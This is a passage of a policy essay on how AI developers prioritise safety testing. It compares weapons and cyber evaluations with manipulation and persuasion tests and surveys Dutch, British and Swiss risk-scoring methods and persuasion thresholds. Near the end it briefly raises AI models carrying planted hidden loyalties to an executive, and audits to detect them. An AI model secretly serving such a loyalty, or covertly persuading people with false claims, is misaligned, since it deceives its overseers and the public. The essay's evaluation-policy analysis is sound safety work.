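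One explanation for why developers test for weapons and cyber attacks is that these harms can be counted in deaths and dollars. The strict version, in which a numerical threshold decides what gets tested, does not fit the evidence well. OpenAI was already tracking weapons and cyber attacks in 2023, well before California's thresholds became law. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on how clearly they define the risk they will accept, and all twelve got less than 25 per cent, often because they used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Companies without a numerical threshold cannot have used one to choose their tests, yet the twelve companies' frameworks still tended to focus on weapons and cyber attacks.

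A looser version is more plausible. People who draft safety policies may think of a catastrophe as an event with many deaths or very large financial losses, whether or not they write down a figure. That would favour the same domains. This version is also much harder to test, because budgets don't show how drafters think of a catastrophe. In the same review, most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, so the domains the drafters first thought of are likely to stay on the list.

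### Four other explanations

Emmerson and colleagues provide some direct evidence on how easily tests can be scored automatically. They measured agreement between graders on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people agreed about as well on manipulation (0.79) as on cyber (0.78), but the two AI graders matched the people less well on manipulation (0.66 and 0.71) than on cyber (0.89 and 0.84). Manipulation questions were also harder to reword automatically. A human reviewer judged that only 16 of 24 reworded versions still tested the same harm, compared with 22 of 24 for cyber and 19 of 24 for weapons. The samples are small, but they suggest that automation works less reliably for manipulation.

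The dashboard has more manipulation tests than tests of any other kind, so the difficulty of testing cannot explain a general shortage of them. It may affect which kind researchers build. They can score a refusal automatically, so they produce many refusal tests and few that measure belief. But difficulty is not decisive, since biology researchers ran the laboratory trial with novices even though they could not automate the work.

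**Demand from national security agencies.** Governments have long employed people to work on weapons and network attacks, and an AI institute with a security mission will find it easy to work with them. The British contracts fit this account. Weapons and cyber also receive 47.5 per cent of the money in the European risk lots, although the AI Office is a market regulator rather than a security agency. Foreign propaganda such as Storm-1516 is also a security problem, so security demand explains the attention to weapons and cyber better than it explains any neglect of influence operations.

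**Cost and ethics of human studies.** Cost looks like the weakest explanation. If AISI spread its £5 million for participants evenly across 40 to 60 studies, that would come to £83,000 to £125,000 per study. At that rate, the European manipulation lot would cover participants for roughly 8 to 12 studies, but no other expenses. Frontier developers could easily afford more.

Ethics is a more serious obstacle. The covert field experiment by Velez and colleagues would have failed if users had known what their assistant was doing. A more realistic study might try to deceive voters shortly before an election, which would risk causing the harm it was meant to measure. Biology evaluators face the same problem and use harmless substitutes. AISI's tender limited all biological research to peaceful applications. Persuasion researchers can likewise use unfamiliar issues, tell participants the truth afterwards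 and correct false claims. Studies with these precautions are less realistic but still possible.

OpenAI's preference for monitoring manipulation after release is a better explanation than cost for why manipulation testing differs from cyber testing. Testing before release has limited value for manipulation because a persuasion score doesn't show who would use the model or how many people would listen, whereas a simulated cyber attack includes much of a real one. The European Commission evidently still considers testing worth paying for, since its manipulation lot includes new evaluations as well as regular briefings on incidents.

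These explanations can all be partly true. A security agency may prefer cyber tests because they are easy to score, and developers may doubt the value of persuasion tests partly because nobody has agreed on a unit for measuring the harm from a change of mind.

### Evidence that would separate them

Most current evidence shows how effort is distributed at one moment. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to see how that distribution shifts when one condition changes.

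| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Units | A developer drops its death and dollar thresholds and then spends a larger share on manipulation | The shares stay the same |
| Automatic scoring | Capability tests for persuasion multiply once software can predict how people will respond | Such software appears and developers rarely use it |
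| Security demand | Election or consumer regulators fund much more manipulation testing than security agencies with similar budgets | Both divide their money in about the same way |
| Human studies | Developers run many more persuasion studies when someone else supplies participants and ethical review | They decline the offer |
| Limited value before release | Persuasion scores fail to predict later misuse, while cyber scores succeed | Both predict it about equally well |

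System cards, the reports developers publish with new models, could provide a yearly record of which tests developers run. A reasonable rule, fixed before counting begins, would count each named test once per model, whether public or private, and treat several versions of a test as one. It would place each test in the domain for which the developer uses the result. It would exclude tests of safeguards, because they measure a filter rather than the model's ability.

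Even a careful count of evaluations would be a poor measure of effort. Under this rule, eight short biology quizzes with different names would count as eight evaluations, and Google DeepMind's large manipulation study would count as one. A developer could also raise its manipulation count with little work by adding the dashboard's refusal benchmarks. Staff hours and spending by domain would be more informative, especially if developers reported test design separately from test runs, because a new persuasion experiment may need months of design, while a team can rerun an old cyber test on every model.

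The European contracts may provide an unusually direct test of whether the lack of a suitable unit is holding back testing for manipulation. The contractors have to propose thresholds for manipulation as well as for weapons and cyber, under a law that doesn't require them to count deaths or dollars. If they produce a manipulation threshold that evaluators can use and developers still don't test against it, the missing unit will no longer be a good explanation. If developers adopt it quickly, the missing unit probably was holding them back.

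## Scoring harms that deaths and dollars miss

Governments already compare floods, pandemics, cyber attacks and foreign propaganda, and some score harms that can't be counted. Vlek (2013), in *How Solid Is the Dutch (and the British) National Risk Assessment?*, names the Netherlands and the United Kingdom as the leaders in this work since 2007. AI developers and regulators could use these methods to weigh persuasion and concentration of power against deaths and financial losses. They could also set separate thresholds for persuasion, or reserve part of the testing budget for harms that rankings miss.

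### The Dutch scale for damage to democracy

Five research institutes and the two Dutch intelligence services lead the National Network of Safety and Security Analysts (ANV), which assesses risks for the Dutch government. Its analysts write a scenario and score it on 18 criteria, each from A (limited) to E (catastrophic). ANV's *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), the scoring guide, sets these scales for three of the criteria:

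| Class | Deaths | Costs over five years | Damage to the democratic legal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Under 10 | Under €50 million | One or two parts, limited damage |
| B | 10 to 100 | €50 million to €500 million | Three or four parts, limited damage |
| C | 100 to 1,000 | €500 million to €5 billion | One or two parts, at least one considerably; three or four parts, one considerably; or all five, limited damage |
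| D | 1,000 to 10,000 | €5 billion to €50 billion | Three or four parts, at least two considerably; or all five, one or two considerably |
| E | Over 10,000 | Over €50 billion | All five parts, at least three considerably; or four parts, all considerably |

The five parts are political representation, public administration, public order and security, independent courts, and constitutional rights and freedoms. If the damage is limited everywhere but lasts more than six months, the score rises by one class.

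The guide describes what counts as considerable damage to each part. For the courts, one example is parliament taking decisions incompatible with the separation of powers. Rights count as considerably damaged if elected representatives approve their loss. A legal and bloodless seizure of power can therefore score highly. A coup like Myanmar's in 2021 would probably reach E for its damage to parliament, the courts and civil rights, even before the death toll was known.

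The class boundaries also imply exchange rates between different harms. The cost boundaries are set at €5 million per death, compared with $20 million per casualty in the American state laws. Considerable damage to a single part of the democratic order falls in the same class as 100 to 1,000 deaths. "Costs" include lost income as well as damaged property, so the Jaguar Land Rover attack would fall in class C, although it would probably not meet California's property test.

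ANV's *Dutch National Risk Assessment 2022* (2023) includes a scenario in which Russia inflames an argument about refugees with a deepfake of ministers seeming to blame migrants for a wave of COVID-19. The analysts gave the scenario an A for deaths, a B for costs and a D for damage to the democratic order, because they expected a considerable loss of trust in politicians and public administration. They rated it "serious" overall and very likely. They rated a terrorist attack with a biological weapon one class lower, as "substantial", and a pandemic modelled on COVID-19 as "catastrophic". The method ranks particular scenarios, so these ratings don't show that propaganda is generally worse than biological weapons.

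The Dutch government's *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (2026) confirms that national security policy still relies on the assessment. But the scale has two weaknesses that matter for AI. It counts any loss of trust in government as harm, even when the loss is deserved, so an accurate report of widespread corruption could score as badly as a deepfake. It also handles slow harm poorly. ANV calls covert foreign influence a "slow burn" that may pass a point of no return before anyone notices, but its analysts describe such latent threats only in words and don't score them. A company that gradually became more powerful than the governments around it would probably go unscored too.

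### Britain's worst dimension and Switzerland's prices

The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains that British officials score a risk from 0 to 5 on each of several kinds of impact, then combine the scores. A "moderate" risk, level 3, involves up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion would fall at about this level.

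The way officials combine scores greatly affects how serious a persuasion risk appears. In an earlier edition of the UK Government's *National risk register of civil emergencies*, the overall impact was the mean of five scores: deaths, illness and injury, social disruption, economic harm and psychological impact. An influence operation that scored 0, 0, 1, 1 and 5 would have a mean of 1.4 and look minor. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) instead describes overall impact as driven by the most severe consequences across seven dimensions, which would put the same operation close to 5.

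The seven dimensions are human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, international order and the environment. Democracy is not among them, so a rigged election would have to be counted as harm to behaviour or security. The 2026 register does include a new risk covering interference in democracy. Officials assess slow risks by a different method, and the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 of them. This avoids measuring gradual harms on a scale designed for sudden events such as explosions and floods, but it also means that readers cannot tell from the assessments whether a slow loss of democratic control is worse than a cyber attack.

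Britain's rule for including a risk in the assessment could be useful for AI. An internal guide published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) generally requires evidence that an event has at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in the next year. For deliberate attacks, officials can instead rely on credible evidence that someone has the intent and capability and that the country is vulnerable. Nobody can estimate the yearly chance of an AI-assisted coup, but investigators can sometimes document intent and capability.

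Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection converts different kinds of harm, including those with no market price, into francs so that it can add them into a single total. It uses twelve indicators of damage, such as loss of confidence in the state and its institutions, and divides each into eight classes, with damage rising roughly threefold from one class to the next. It then values each unit of damage at what society would pay to avoid it.

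Such a total depends heavily on the prices officials choose. Suppose they value a year of lost trust at 500 francs a person. A campaign that causes this loss in 2 million people then does 1 billion francs of damage. At 50 francs a person, the same campaign does 100 million francs of damage. A Swiss-style price would at least let officials compare persuasion with other risks in money terms.

### What weight democracy would need

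Developers could instead keep the scores separate until the last step and then state how much each one counts. The scores below are hypothetical, on a scale from 0 to 5.

| | Biology | Cyber | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Money | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Democratic damage | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| **Deaths and money only, weighted equally** | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| **All three weighted equally** | 3.67 | 3 | 2.67 |
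| **Half the weight on democratic damage** | 3.25 | 2.75 | 3.25 |

If democratic damage gets no weight, persuasion comes last by a wide margin. It overtakes cyber when that weight exceeds 40 per cent, and biology when it exceeds 50 per cent. Ranking persuasion first therefore requires an explicit value judgement, which others can dispute, that democratic damage should count for more than deaths and money combined.

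Leaving democratic damage out gives it a weight of zero, which is no better justified than the weights critics can reasonably call arbitrary. *The validity of the preference profiles used for evaluating impacts*, by Willis, Potoglou and colleagues, examined whether the sets of weights in the Dutch national assessment were valid and how best to develop representative ones. Instead of settling on one set, a developer could publish the scores with the 40 and 50 per cent crossover points and let readers apply their own weights.

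False precision is a harder problem. Lowering persuasion's score for democratic damage from 5 to 4 would break the tie at 3.25 and bring its total down to 2.75, level with cyber. The classes are also so broad that 10,001 deaths and 7 million deaths both score E on the Dutch scale, which therefore gives no extra weight to the extreme tolls that put biology first in a count of expected deaths. Adding a class for deaths in the millions would fix that. The British rule of emphasising the worst dimension would not separate the three domains, because each scores 5 on at least one dimension.

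Evaluators can also decline to give an exact number, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* did for biology. For persuasion, they could score democratic damage as "3 to 5" and state what evidence would narrow the range. With half the weight on democracy, the total would be between 2.25 and 3.25.

### Thresholds designed for persuasion

A threshold for persuasion doesn't need a common scale, because developers only have to use it to decide when to add safeguards. The most obvious version compares a model with expert humans, and might be set at a lead of 5 points over skilled persuaders. In the contests run by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI led professional canvassers by 5.9 points and coached debaters by 4.1, so it would cross that threshold only against the canvassers. It would also fall short if testers held it to roughly human length and speed. A usable threshold would have to specify the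 opponents, topics and conditions in advance.

Reach is easier to define, for example as a million people having a political conversation with a covert campaign's chatbot. But a developer can measure it only after release, and only on its own service. The Breakout Scale also fails to capture private conversations.

Cost per person persuaded combines the size of the effect with the expense of finding an audience:

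cost per person persuaded = (cost of recruiting a listener + cost of the conversation) ÷ share of listeners who change their minds

If recruiting a listener costs $2, the conversation costs 10 cents and 5 in 100 listeners change their minds, the cost is $42 per person persuaded. Making the conversation free would lower that only to $40, while doubling the model's persuasiveness would lower it to $21. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* estimated a real-world cost of $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with about $100 for traditional campaigning. If the threshold were half the traditional cost, or about $50, a model would meet it at the low end of that range but not at the high end. Cost per person persuaded comes closest to measuring what a campaign would gain from a model, but it depends on advertising prices that have nothing to do with the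 model.

Developers could also watch for sudden jumps. For AI systems that automate AI research, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes measuring the pace of AI progress, establishing a trend and checking whether a new model breaks it, rather than estimating harm. In the British persuasion experiments, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points, so developers could look more closely at a model that beat its predicted effect by 5 points. This method could miss a model that became dangerously persuasive while staying on trend.

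All of these would let a developer drop the requirement in Google DeepMind's threshold that harm occur "at severe scale". They would separate honest persuasion from deception only if testers measure how well a model convinces people of false claims. They would also do little about concentration of power. For that risk, a yes-or-no finding, such as evidence that a model is secretly loyal to an executive, is a better trigger than a score.

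### Reserving part of the budget

Reserving a share of the budget protects some testing from the ranking altogether. Suppose a developer spends $10 million a year on evaluations and sets aside 15 per cent for persuasion and concentration of power. At the participant costs that Britain's AI Security Institute planned for, that $1.5 million would cover payments to volunteers in roughly 9 to 14 studies, or fewer studies plus some audits for hidden loyalties. The European AI Office did something similar when it gave harmful manipulation its own contract.

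Murray and colleagues advise testing where a result could most change the estimate of a risk. This supports a reserve of this kind, because a first realistic study of a neglected risk may change the estimate more than another run of a familiar test. The same advice is a reason to end the reserve if several years of studies don't change the estimates.

No evidence shows that 15 per cent is better than 5 or 30. A developer could also spend the money on tests that have little to do with persuasion, such as factual exam questions. A regulator could prevent this by requiring specific work, such as an experiment with human participants or an attempt to find a loyalty planted by another team.

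The most serious objection to the reserve is that its money might have prevented deaths if left in biological testing. Suppose an AI-assisted pandemic carries 100 expected deaths a year. If the last $1.5 million of biological testing would reduce that by 1 per cent, moving the money would add one expected death a year, and at 20 per cent it would add 20. Nobody has estimated which figure is closer. The increase may be small where a developer has already added safeguards because its tests could not rule out danger, since another inconclusive test would change little. It would be much larger if the reserve took money from the safeguards themselves, so the money should come only from the testing budget.

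In the Dutch assessment, counting damage to democracy did not push the deadliest risks down the list, which gives some reassurance about such scoring methods. ANV's analysts scored more than 60 scenarios on all 18 criteria, and only the COVID-like pandemic and flooding from the sea finished in the top class.

### Political bias and free speech

Evaluators who decide what counts as manipulation may be harsher on views they dislike. The Dutch guide limits this by scoring effects on institutions and rights instead of who won. British officials have experts from industry, charities, universities and local bodies challenge their assessments. Both safeguards are weaker when the government is the threat. Intelligence services help run the Dutch network, and a government that wanted to entrench itself would have a strong interest in how its own conduct was scored.

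Evaluators can test an AI model by asking it for the same kind of deceptive message on behalf of opposing parties. Even a fair test may give lopsided results. In Lin's election experiments, chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-leaning candidates. People would probably accuse a developer of bias for reporting such a finding, and they would be right to do so if the developer suppressed it. Publishing the questions and scoring rules would let people from each party check the result.

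Safeguards added after a model is tested might restrict speech, even though the testing itself doesn't. If a developer responded to a high persuasion score by blocking political arguments, a small party that relied on the model to write its leaflets would lose more than a large party with paid staff. The Dutch scale partly accounts for this danger because it counts lost freedom of expression as damage to the democratic order. A government that suppressed lawful speech to stop propaganda would therefore increase the harm measured on that scale.

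A developer could protect honest argument by limiting its threshold to false claims and hidden identities. That rule would miss accurate but frightening stories, such as the *Chicago Tribune*'s report of a doctor's death after vaccination. Extending the rule to misleading uses of facts would catch a model that spread such stories to frighten people, but someone would have to judge which facts a speaker should have included.
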